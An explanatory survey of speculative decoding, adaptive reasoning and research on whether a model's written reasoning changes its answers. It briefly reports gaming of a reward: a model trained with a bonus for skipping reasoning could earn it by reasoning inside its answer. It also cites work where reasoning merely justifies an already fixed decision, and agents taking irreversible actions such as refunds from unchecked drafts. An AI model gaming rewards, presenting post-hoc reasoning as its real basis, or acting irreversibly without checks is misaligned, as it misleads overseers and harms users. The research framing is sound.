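Running a slow process on every decision usually takes a lot of time. Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up large language models, makes it practical. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks all of them at once, in about the time it would take to generate one, and replaces the first token that fails the check.

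### Why checking is faster than writing

A language model writes one token per pass through its network, and each token depends on the ones before it. If a large model is continuing the sentence "The queen would then", it can't compute what follows "be" until it has chosen "be", so three more words take at least three passes. If a small model has already drafted "be trapped there", the large model can compute its next-word probabilities after "then", "be" and "trapped" in a single pass, because it already has the words before each position.

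The large model's checking pass takes little longer than an ordinary one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) explains that the bottleneck is often reading the model's weights from memory rather than arithmetic, and the weights are read once per pass however many positions the model processes. *Speculative Thinking* (2025) found that processing several tokens together took nearly the same time as generating one. The method needs spare computing capacity, so it doesn't help on hardware that is already fully occupied.

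### The acceptance rule

Let q be the small model's probabilities for the next token and p the large model's. One round works as follows:

1. The small model drafts g tokens, sampling each from q.
2. The large model computes p for every drafted position, and for the position after the draft, in one pass.
3. Working from left to right, the program accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
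4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the normalised positive part of p − q. That means subtracting q from p, setting negative values to zero and rescaling the remainder to add up to 1.
5. If it accepts the whole draft, it samples one extra token from p.

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, with q = (0.7, 0.3) and p = (0.5, 0.5). The small model drafts A too often, so the program accepts a drafted A with probability 0.5/0.7 = 5/7. An accepted A therefore occurs with probability 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5, and a rejected A with probability 0.2. The program always accepts a drafted B, which contributes 0.3. The positive part of p − q is (0, 0.2), which normalises to (0, 1), so every replacement is B. The total probability of B is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the output follows p exactly.

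The same cancellation works for any p and q. A token x is drafted and accepted with probability min(p(x), q(x)). It appears as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), because the overall probability of rejection equals the normalising constant and cancels it. These two probabilities add up to p(x), so a poor draft model makes the system slower but doesn't change the distribution of its output.

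### How many tokens each pass produces

The acceptance rate, a, is the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens, averaged over positions. In the example it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

Every pass of the large model produces at least one token, either a replacement or the extra one. It produces a second if the first draft token is accepted, which has probability a, and a third if the first two are accepted, which has probability a² if acceptances are independent. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

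1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this is 3.36.

Drafting also takes time. If one pass of the small model takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the speedup is the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + gc. With c = 0.05, the four-token draft gives 3.36/1.2, or 2.8 times the normal speed. A 20-token draft would produce 4.95 tokens per pass but run only 2.5 times as fast, because the small model would spend so much time on tokens that the program discards. Total computation also rises. With a four-token draft, the large model processes five positions for every 3.36 tokens it keeps, about 49 per cent more than usual.

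Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on English-to-German translation with an 11-billion-parameter model. When both models always chose their most probable token, a 77-million-parameter draft model had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made translation 3.4 times as fast. An 800-million-parameter draft model had an acceptance rate of 0.82 but made translation only 1.7 times as fast, because drafting took longer. Even a lookup table that predicted each token from the previous one, with an acceptance rate of about 0.2, gave an estimated speedup of 1.25 times.

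### A default answer that is always checked

Speculative decoding resembles default-interventionist control, since the small model's draft stands unless the large model changes it. But the large model checks every token, so the system needs no confidence gate to decide when to check. Suppose the small model gives a token a probability of 0.97 and the large model gives it 0.01. A confidence gate would accept this token, while the acceptance rule rejects it about 99 per cent of the time.

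Speculative decoding avoids the circularity that De Neys found in conflict-based gates, because the slow model runs every time. It saves time by having the slow model check several positions in one pass.

The guarantee covers only agreement with the large model, so if the large model alone would give a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, the pair will too. The rule can also replace a correct draft with the large model's mistake.

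Speculative decoding doesn't give an agent a quick action to fall back on either, because no token is final until the large model has checked it. If the chess agent's reasoning model ran 2.8 times as fast, it would still need about 3.6 seconds per move, compared with 30 milliseconds for the policy.

### Giving up exact agreement

A designer can gain speed by accepting more drafts. Leviathan and colleagues describe a version that multiplies q by a lenience factor between 0 and 1 before comparing it with p. With a factor of 0.5 in the two-token example, the method compares (0.35, 0.15) with (0.5, 0.5) and accepts every draft, so the output follows the small model's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Still, no token can appear with more than twice its probability under the large model. For the translation models, they calculated that a factor of 0.1 would raise the speedup from 2.5 to 5 times, but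 a token could then appear with up to ten times its probability under the large model.

*Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason for departing from the large model: the small one is sometimes better. An ordinary confidence gate uses only the small model's confidence, but speculative decoding provides both models' probabilities at every position. One of the paper's rules acts as an arbiter rather than a gate by comparing the two. It keeps the small model's distribution unless its highest probability falls below the large model's by more than a set margin.

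On translation, the best of their rules that compare the models' highest probabilities matched the large model's quality at 1.95 times its speed. A lenient form of speculative decoding did so at 1.61 times. When they paired Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters on eight language benchmarks, a rule that judges each drafted token separately often outperformed the larger model alone. These gains depend on the models' confidence being informative, which exact speculative decoding doesn't require.

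### Checking whole reasoning steps

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and the exact wording of most of this text doesn't matter. "9/s + t/60 = 4" and "four hours equals 9/s plus t/60" express the same step, but a token-by-token check would probably reject one as a draft of the other.

In *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the small model therefore drafts a whole step at a time. The large model reads the step and scores it from 0 to 9. If the score meets a threshold, such as 7, the system keeps the step; otherwise the large model writes its own. Scoring takes about as long as generating one or two tokens. On mathematics and science questions, SpecReason was 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the large model alone, and its accuracy was 0.4 to 9.0 percentage points higher.

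Much of the gain in accuracy came from a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The small model reasons more briefly, so SpecReason reached an answer within the limit more often. On a set of competition problems, SpecReason beat the large model by 16.2 points with a limit of 4,096 tokens and by 4.7 points with a limit of 8,192.

Liu and He (2026), in *ConfSpec*, retested SpecReason with limits of 32,000 tokens or more, which remove most of this advantage. They compared it with two methods in which the large model writes its own version of each step, which is then checked for the same meaning as the small model's draft. In *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025), a separate judge does this check. In ConfSpec, the small model does it, but passes it to the large model when its confidence is below 0.9. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks and speed relative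 to the large model, for two pairs of models.

| Method | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek speed | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 82.0% | 1.00× | 86.3% | 1.00× |
| SpecReason, threshold 7 | 64.8% | 1.72× | 68.0% | 1.36× |
| SpecReason, threshold 9 | 76.5% | 0.96× | 80.5% | 1.09× |
| Lookahead Reasoning | 81.3% | 1.39× | 85.7% | 1.20× |
| ConfSpec | 81.5% | 1.68× | 86.2% | 1.30× |
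| Exact speculative decoding | As large model | 1.45× | As large model | 1.37× |

At a threshold of 7, SpecReason lost about 17 points with the DeepSeek models. Liu and He attribute this to fluent but wrong steps that receive high scores. The right threshold varies between models, and SpecReason's developers had used a different large model, so part of the loss may come from a poor setting. But raising the threshold to 9 removed nearly all the speedup, and accuracy was still below the large model's.

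ConfSpec brings a confidence gate back into the checking step, and its results depend on the gate's threshold. With the DeepSeek models, accuracy fell to 72.6 per cent at a threshold of 0.8, and to 60.9 per cent when the small model made every comparison. With the Qwen3 models, exact speculative decoding was faster than ConfSpec and carried no risk of lower accuracy. The two methods combined ran 2.04 times as fast as the large model alone with DeepSeek and 1.65 times as fast with Qwen3.

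Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026) point out in *From Tokens to Steps* that when exact decoding checks long reasoning token by token, it can let through a wrong step that affects everything after it. Their system instead checks each step using the models' internal signals, such as how strongly the step draws on the question and on earlier accepted steps. They report that accuracy improved by 3.6 per cent and delay fell by about 11 per cent.

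### Guessing an agent's next action

An agent often waits for a model to choose an action or for a tool to return a result. *Speculative Actions*, by Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), presents a method that uses this time to prepare the next step. In their chess experiment, a fast version of GPT-5 guessed the opponent's move while the opponent was still thinking, and the player started analysing replies to the guesses. If a guess was right, the player kept that analysis. When the fast model made three guesses per turn, one of them was right 54.7 per cent of the time, and games took 19.5 per cent less time.

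Checking is no longer quick here, because the system has to wait for the opponent's actual move. The system instead saves time by overlapping one step with the next. Ye and colleagues show that guessing one step ahead can cut the total time by at most half, even if every guess is instant and correct. By their formula, if 54.7 per cent of guesses are correct, the saving is at most about 35 per cent.

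*LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drafts several actions ahead. A 0.6-billion-parameter model proposes two or three actions and tries out any tool calls in a copy of the environment. A large model with about 31 or 32 billion parameters then generates its own action at each of the resulting points in parallel, so each check requires a full generation, including any reasoning. The agent keeps the drafted actions up to the first mismatch, where it takes the large model's action instead.

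Training the small model on the large model's past actions raised their rate of agreement from 2–25 per cent to 64–75 per cent. Agents ran 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast. On tool-using tasks, success rose in eight of 16 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in three, and no change was larger than three tasks.

The agent takes only actions that the large model generated at that point, but this guarantee is weaker than the one for tokens. Running several generations at once can change what the large model chooses, so a whole task may still go differently. Requiring an exact match may also reject good drafts. On one customer-support benchmark, the large model's actions matched those from its own other runs only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the trained small model.

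### When a drafted action cannot be undone

A program can't undo a sent email the way it can delete a rejected token. Suppose a support agent's small model drafts a refund, while the large model would first look up the order. If the agent saves time by issuing the refund before the large model checks it, it will have sent the money by the time the large model rejects the draft.

High confidence in a draft doesn't solve this problem. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drafts tool calls by retrieving similar calls from a user's history. An outdated call can resemble the current request as closely as the right one does, so requiring a high similarity score reduces irreversible mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. *SPECMEM* instead labels each tool by whether it is safe to run early. The small model can still draft a call to an unsafe tool, but the agent waits for the large model to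 confirm the call before running it. This prevents irreversible mistakes from unconfirmed drafts as long as the labels are right, but it doesn't prevent harmful calls that the large model itself chooses.

In *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, Fareed (2026) would allow an early call in three cases: it has no side effects, the corrected call would overwrite its effect, or the system can hold back the effect until the check is complete. Other calls must wait, however likely the guess is to be right, because the calculation of expected benefit counts only wasted computation as the harm from a wrong guess. Song and colleagues note that deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss. That deletion wouldn't qualify under Fareed's second case either, because deleting the right file afterwards doesn't restore the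 wrong one.

An agent can run many more calls early if it holds back their effects. TomasuLLM, a system for coding agents by Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), runs drafted commands in private copies of the files. It releases a result only if the main model issues the same command and the files the command read haven't changed. If the main model edits a file after an early syntax check, for example, the system discards the result and runs the check again. TomasuLLM completed 100 software-repair tasks 1.31 times as fast as an ordinary agent, and an audit of 4,010 validation records found no wrongly accepted results. Commands with irreversible effects still run one at a time, after the main model has issued them. *AOSpec* (2026) likewise excludes effects that a sandbox can't isolate.

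An agent can act on the draft at once if a later action can fully replace the earlier one. Ye and colleagues tested this by tuning a Linux setting that controls how long each program runs before another gets a turn. A fast model changed the setting every second, and a slow one overwrote it every 10 to 15 seconds. During a 20-second test, the 95th-percentile delay for requests averaged 37.9 milliseconds with both models and 54.0 with the slow model alone. The fast model alone settled on a worse setting, with a delay of 36.2 milliseconds compared with 30.3 for the pair. Acting before the slow model has checked the answer is safe here only because a few seconds at a poor setting do no lasting damage.

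## Language models that can answer with or without reasoning

Speculative decoding uses two separate models, but many language models can now serve as both the fast and the slow process, because the same network can answer at once or write out a long chain of reasoning first. The chess agent's designer could use one such model for every move, with reasoning off in simple positions and on in difficult ones. The agent would still need a rule for when to reason. The reasoning would also have to change the queen move when that move is wrong, and the model might instead write a long justification for it.

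### How current systems choose

With some models, the developer chooses whether the model reasons before answering. To use reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of Anthropic's 2025 models, the developer must turn it on and set a token budget for it, according to AWS's documentation.

GPT-5, also from 2025, automates the choice. According to OpenAI, a router sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a separate reasoning model. The choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router on measured correctness, people's preferences among responses, and cases where users switch models themselves. A user who finds a quick answer poor and switches to the reasoning model is acting as a gate, so the router partly learns to predict which quick answers people would reject.

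The fast models soon began to make this choice too. Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.1 Instant can decide when to reason before it responds. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing harder questions from free users and Go subscribers to its reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. TechRadar later found that automatic selection was still an option in a ChatGPT menu.

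With the strongest models of late 2026, the developer sets a level of effort and the model chooses how much to reason within it. Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that developers can't turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic, Claude models almost always reason at high effort, the default. At medium they may skip reasoning on simple questions, and at low they skip it on simple tasks where speed matters most. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists a no-reasoning setting for the faster GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In Anthropic's coding tool, effort also affects how many files the model reads and how much it checks, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*.

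All of these are pre-emptive choices, because the person, router or model picks a mode before there is an answer to evaluate. But Claude can also reason between tool calls, so if its code fails a test, it can work out why and fix the mistake. Over a whole task this resembles default-interventionist control, with the failed test as the trigger. A developer can also build this kind of control deliberately. GPT-6 lets a program raise the effort partway through a conversation, so the program could request an answer at low effort, check it, and request another at high effort if the check fails.

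### Training a model to choose

*Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (2025) points out that whether a model reasons at length depends mainly on the first token it writes. One token starts a chain of reasoning and another starts the answer, so developers can teach a model when to reason by changing the probabilities of those tokens.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to choose whether to reason before answering. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and a bonus of 0.05 for answering without reasoning. Suppose it gets a problem right 90 per cent of the time with reasoning and 87 per cent without. Skipping the reasoning then earns an average of 0.92 rather than 0.90, so the model learns to skip it. If accuracy without reasoning were 80 per cent, skipping would earn only 0.85 and the model would learn to reason. The original model always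 reasoned, so Zhang and colleagues forced half of the training answers to begin without reasoning.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on three mathematics tests. Each cell gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

| Test | Original, always reasoning | Original, never reasoning | After AdaptThink | Share answered without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
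| GSM8K (primary school) | 87.9%, 682 | 85.1%, 283 | 91.0%, 309 | 99.6% |
| MATH-500 (school competitions) | 90.2%, 3,674 | 80.6%, 697 | 92.0%, 1,875 | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 53.5%, 10,306 | 24.2%, 1,929 | 55.6%, 8,599 | 6.3% |

On average, the trained model's answers were 40 per cent shorter and its accuracy was 2.3 points higher. Choosing well when to reason can't explain all of the accuracy gain. On GSM8K the trained model almost never reasoned, yet it scored 6 points higher than the original model did without reasoning, so the training must also have improved the quick answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the bonus improved on AIME too, from 29.4 to 34.8 per cent, while reasoning on nearly every problem. The shorter answers are better evidence than the accuracy gain that the model learned when to reason.

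The model could also earn the bonus by reasoning inside its answer. Zhang and colleagues searched the answers for words such as "wait" and "alternatively". These appeared in 4.2 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers without reasoning, up from 0.9 per cent before training, so the problem was small. The learned choice of whether to reason also carried over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The model skipped reasoning on only 16 per cent of the questions, but its answers were 32 per cent shorter and just as accurate.

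*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) reports similar savings for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 46.2 per cent fewer tokens and 4.1 per cent higher accuracy. Other training methods work less well. *Ada-RS* (2026) compared several on tool use and found that one common method left the model reasoning on every request.

A choice of mode made at the first token can't account for difficulties that appear later. *PATS* (2025) therefore switches modes during the solution. This is closer to a gate, since the choice can depend on how the work is going. *PATS* beat random switching by 4.9 points and used 23 per cent fewer tokens.

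### Three ways to test whether reasoning changes the answer

Suppose the chess model picks queen takes knight when it has to answer at once, but picks the rook move after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Researchers have three main ways to find out when and why the answer changed.

1. **Forcing an answer.** They cut off the reasoning after, say, 0, 500 and 1,000 tokens and make the model answer each time. If it picks the queen at 500 and the rook at 1,000, something in between changed its answer.
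2. **Reading activations.** Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally for each token. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from them. The probe can run at every token without interrupting the reasoning.
3. **Editing the reasoning.** They delete a passage, or insert a mistake, and let the model continue. If the model goes back to the queen move once the line about the trapped queen is gone, that line mattered.

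Each method has a weakness. Forcing an answer puts the model in a situation that is rare in normal use. A probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not be using that information yet. Editing the written reasoning directly tests whether it affects the answer, but some models now do part of their reasoning outside the text. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does this with a method called recurrent depth.

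### Recall questions and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used forced answers and probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where most questions test recall, with GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions usually take several steps. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning as it appeared and reported whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

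On MMLU, both the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before Gemini could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this pattern as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near zero means that the answer became predictable from the activations and from the text at about the same pace.

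| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90 per cent from start to finish. In one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change.

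In another example, the model had to work out what a line of Python 3 code would print. At first the probe's top answer was the one for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model considered how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to the right answer. This is a genuine override, and a confidence gate that stopped the reasoning at 90 per cent would have prevented it.

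Stopping early in this way reduces accuracy only slightly on average. When Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, the model kept 97 per cent of its MMLU accuracy and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 per cent also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens, so even on hard questions much of the text comes after the answer is fairly predictable.

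Phrases that sound like second thoughts are a weak guide to what is happening inside the model. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations appeared in 4.5 per cent of steps in the less confident MMLU responses, and in 2 per cent of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout. They did not reliably come before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

The difficulty of a question depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the accuracy of the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The small model apparently had to work out answers that the large model could recall.

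Forecasting falls between recall and hard science in how much reasoning helps. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) made a forecasting model answer questions about future events without reasoning first. On 67 per cent of test questions, and 56 per cent of those from early 2026, this immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning mostly made the model favour its leading answer more strongly. It raised accuracy slightly, mainly on questions that were hard but answerable.

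The AdaptThink results give a rough idea of how many answers reasoning changes in mathematics. On AIME, reasoning raised the original 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 29 points, which means it corrected 29 more answers than it made wrong in every 100 attempts. The gain was 10 points on MATH-500 and 3 on GSM8K, but reasoning made the model slightly less accurate on the easiest MATH-500 problems. These figures probably understate what written work contributes, because even without reasoning the model wrote solutions averaging 1,929 tokens on AIME.

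Reasoning also helps when a model has to compare sources. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examined multi-document questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with reasoning on. In 38 per cent of these cases, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile contradictory documents, and in 28 per cent it had missed the most relevant document. Jev made a similar mistake when it trusted an outdated summary over a log.

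### Decisions that come before the reasoning

An agent may choose an action earlier than it settles on an answer to a science question. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether reasoning models decide to call a tool before or after they reason about it. A probe predicted the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning.

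The researchers then altered the activations along the direction that the probe associated with the decision, to test whether it caused the decision. This reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test. After a reversal, the reasoning often justified the new decision instead of arguing against it. For example, if an agent was initially inclined to issue a refund and the intervention turned it against the refund, its reasoning might just list reasons for refusing.

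The experiment shows that the written reasons can follow from a decision, as Evans supposed people's deliberation often does. But the altered activations could also have influenced how the model weighed the evidence as it wrote, in which case the text still contributed to the decision. Where the intervention reversed only 7 per cent of decisions, either the reasoning or something else in the network prevented most of them from changing.

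### When the model checks its own answer

Reasoning models often check an answer after reaching it. Language models were poor at this in 2023. When researchers asked a chat model to review its answer without outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, it often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct final answers, and the resulting models check their work without being asked.

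Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this checking in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on five mathematics tests, and used a language model to find every point where a possible final answer appeared in the reasoning. Over 90 per cent of the passages between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models.

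| Test | Tokens before first answer | Tokens after it | First answer right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2,300 | 2,100 | 90.9% | 94.7% |
| AMC | 5,700 | 2,600 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 6,300 | 2,900 | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 9,700 | 2,800 | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 11,100 | 2,700 | 62.1% | 64.2% |

In 37 of the 40 combinations of model and test, the final answers were at least as accurate as the first ones. In the other three, accuracy fell. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AMC, for example, fell from 96.4 to 95.8 per cent.

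The figure of 2 per cent understates how useful checking is, because most first answers were already right. The net gain equals about 40 per cent of the wrong first answers on MATH-500, but only about 4 per cent on the two AIME tests, even though there were far more mistakes to correct. The models spent nearly half of their tokens on checking in MATH-500 and only about a fifth in AIME 2025. If checking is a form of override, it is poorly targeted, since it takes up the largest share of tokens where the first answer is most likely to be right.

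Some of the gain on MATH-500 may be a measurement error. Reviewers judged about 6 per cent of the extracted answers faulty, and if the program mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the model would appear to have corrected an error later. A second experiment provides a check on this. Kang and colleagues cut off the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer and had it write up a solution. It got 94.4 per cent of MATH-500 right, compared with 92.2 per cent for its recorded first answers and 97.4 per cent with full reasoning. Across all five tests, stopping early reduced token use by 30 per cent and lowered accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent.

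Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the first answer much more than the checking. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the gain from later checking rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Training on examples of successful corrections didn't help either. The two models replaced a wrong answer with a right one only about 4 to 6 per cent of the time, whether all or none of their training examples contained a successful correction.

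Models sometimes correct themselves before they reach a first answer. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label 15,282 solutions by 15 small models. Self-correction of any kind, including of a single step, appeared in 21 to 55 per cent of solutions by models trained to reason and 3 to 15 per cent of those by ordinary models. They also had the reasoning and ordinary versions of one small model solve the same problems several times. Solutions that included a self-correction were right more often than those that didn't, by 27 percentage points for the reasoning version and 8 for the ordinary version.

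Whether reasoning helps models recover from flaws in their solutions depends on the task. When a solution contained at least one flaw, reasoning models reached the right answer 41 per cent of the time on MATH-500, compared with 18 per cent for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logic test that rewards quick recognition of an argument's form, ordinary models did better, recovering 25 per cent of the time compared with 11 per cent for reasoning models. These rates overstate self-correction somewhat because Nyandwi and colleagues counted lucky guesses, which are right by definition, as flaws.

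Reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested models on Japanese riddles and checked whether the reasoning behind each wrong answer contained the right one. It did for 5 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview's wrong answers and 39 per cent of Grok 4's. Some of these may be passing mentions, but in several cases the model explicitly proposed the right answer, kept searching and settled on another. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) examined questions that models answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it, and found that over-analysis was one of the causes.

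### Justification or computation

The claim that written reasoning merely justifies an answer already settled therefore fits recall questions, many decisions to use a tool, and most of what a model writes after its first answer. It doesn't fit the reasoning that leads to the first answer on a hard problem. On AIME 2025, the first answer comes after about 11,000 tokens on average, so it isn't a quick intuition that the model then defends. Without those tokens, the model usually gets a different answer and often a worse one.

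The GPQA-Diamond results for DeepSeek-R1 count against the stronger claim that, even on hard problems, the network has computed its answer internally before the text reaches it. Early in the reasoning, neither the probe nor a forced answer could recover the final answer. A better probe might find it sooner, but a forced answer uses the whole network, and it would be odd for forced answers to be close to chance if the network had already computed the answer.

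*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that probes could predict from the first few reasoning tokens whether the final answer would be right. The probes may have detected how hard the problem was rather than an answer the model had already reached, much as a chess player can tell that a position is too complicated to solve before choosing a move. An agent might still be able to use this early signal to decide which problems to pass to a different model before generating thousands of tokens on them.

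### Why one network repeats its own mistakes

When the fast and slow processes share a network, they also share its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If the weights encode a wrong date, the quick answer will contain that date and the reasoning is likely to start from it. Reasoning can fix an arithmetic error or add a fact that the quick answer left out, but it can't supply knowledge the network lacks.

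A model often uses the same weights to choose whether to reason and to write the answer, as in the method of *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026). If a question looks easier than it is, the model can therefore give a wrong quick answer, with no reasoning to correct it.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions twice, getting 20 wrong without reasoning and 10 wrong with it. The harm from shared mistakes depends on how many questions it gets wrong both times.

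| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong both ways | 2 | 9 |
| Corrected by reasoning | 18 | 11 |
| Spoiled by reasoning | 8 | 1 |
| Most that a perfect arbiter could get right | 98 | 91 |

The reasoned answers are right 90 times whether the errors are shared or independent. With shared errors, an arbiter can add at most one more right answer, so it is of little use. Agreement between the two answers is also weaker evidence that they are right. If the model gives the same wrong answer both ways, the answers match on 88 questions and are wrong on 9 of those, or about 10 per cent, which is no better than the reasoned answer alone. With independent errors, at most 2 of 74 matching answers would be wrong.

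Real models probably fall somewhere between these cases. Reasoning left 67 per cent of the forecasts unchanged, and any of those that were wrong were wrong in both modes. But reasoning can remove some shared mistakes. Bailo's reasoner in Doom had the fast models' habit of collecting items when its reasoning was off, but not when it was on.

Sampling the reasoning several times does not reliably catch the errors that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using the same weights in both modes, and had them answer every question eight times. Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, they matched 30 per cent of the time without reasoning and 49 per cent with it. Reasoning raised this figure in all ten combinations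 of model size and test. It also did so when the comparison was limited to questions that were difficult in both modes, in all nine combinations that had enough of them.

This measures repetition within each mode, not overlap between them. The model still made far fewer mistakes with reasoning. On MATH-500, a majority vote over the eight answers gained about the same share of the available improvement in both modes. But when a model is wrong with reasoning, asking it again is more likely to produce the same wrong answer than it is without reasoning.

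Confidence may not help either. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. If a designer tuned a confidence gate on the quick answers and then applied it to the reasoned ones, the gate would defer wrong answers less often than right ones. A test that the model can't influence, such as running the code it wrote, avoids this problem. A second model with different training may also help if it makes different mistakes.

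## Calculating which arrangement suits which conditions

Nobody has run the same two models under all three arrangements, so we can't tell from published scores which arrangement is best. The small calculation below can show what the answer depends on. It is original to this reference, and its inputs are invented round numbers.

Suppose a fast process takes 0.05 seconds and is right on 70 per cent of decisions. A slow process takes 10 seconds. It is right on 95 per cent of the decisions that the fast one gets right and on 60 per cent of those it gets wrong. In 1,000 decisions, that gives:

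| | Slow process right | Slow process wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast process right | 665 | 35 |
| Fast process wrong | 180 | 120 |

The slow process alone is right 845 times. Compared with the fast process, it corrects 180 answers and spoils 35.

### Accuracy and delay

Suppose the default-interventionist agent's gate defers 70 per cent of the fast process's wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. In 1,000 decisions, it then defers 210 wrong answers and 140 right ones, or 35 per cent of the total. The slow process corrects 126 of the wrong answers and spoils 7 of the right ones, so the agent is right 700 + 126 − 7 = 819 times. Its mean delay is 0.05 + 0.35 × 10 = 3.55 seconds.

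For any gate, let h be the share of fast errors it catches and f the share of right answers it defers:

- accuracy = 0.7 + 0.18h − 0.035f
- mean delay = 0.05 + 10 × (0.3h + 0.7f)

The parallel pair runs both processes on every decision. Exactly one of the two answers is right on 215 decisions. If the arbiter picks that answer with probability r, the pair's accuracy is 0.665 + 0.215r.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Mean delay |
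|---|---|---|
| Fast process alone | 70.0% | 0.05 s |
| Default-interventionist | 81.9% | 3.55 s |
| Parallel, r = 80% | 83.7% | 10 s |
| Slow process alone | 84.5% | 10 s |
| Parallel, r = 95% | 86.9% | 10 s |

An arbiter that is right 80 per cent of the time makes the agent worse than having no arbiter. When only one answer is right, it is the slow one in 180 of 215 cases, so a rule that always trusts the slow process already has an r of 83.7 per cent. The arbiter has to beat that figure. (The match with the 83.7 per cent accuracy in the table is a coincidence.)

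### What a second of delay is worth

Let c be the cost of one second, measured in errors. If c is 0.01, waiting 100 seconds is as bad as making one mistake. Each arrangement then scores its accuracy minus c times its delay, and two arrangements tie when

c = difference in accuracy / difference in delay

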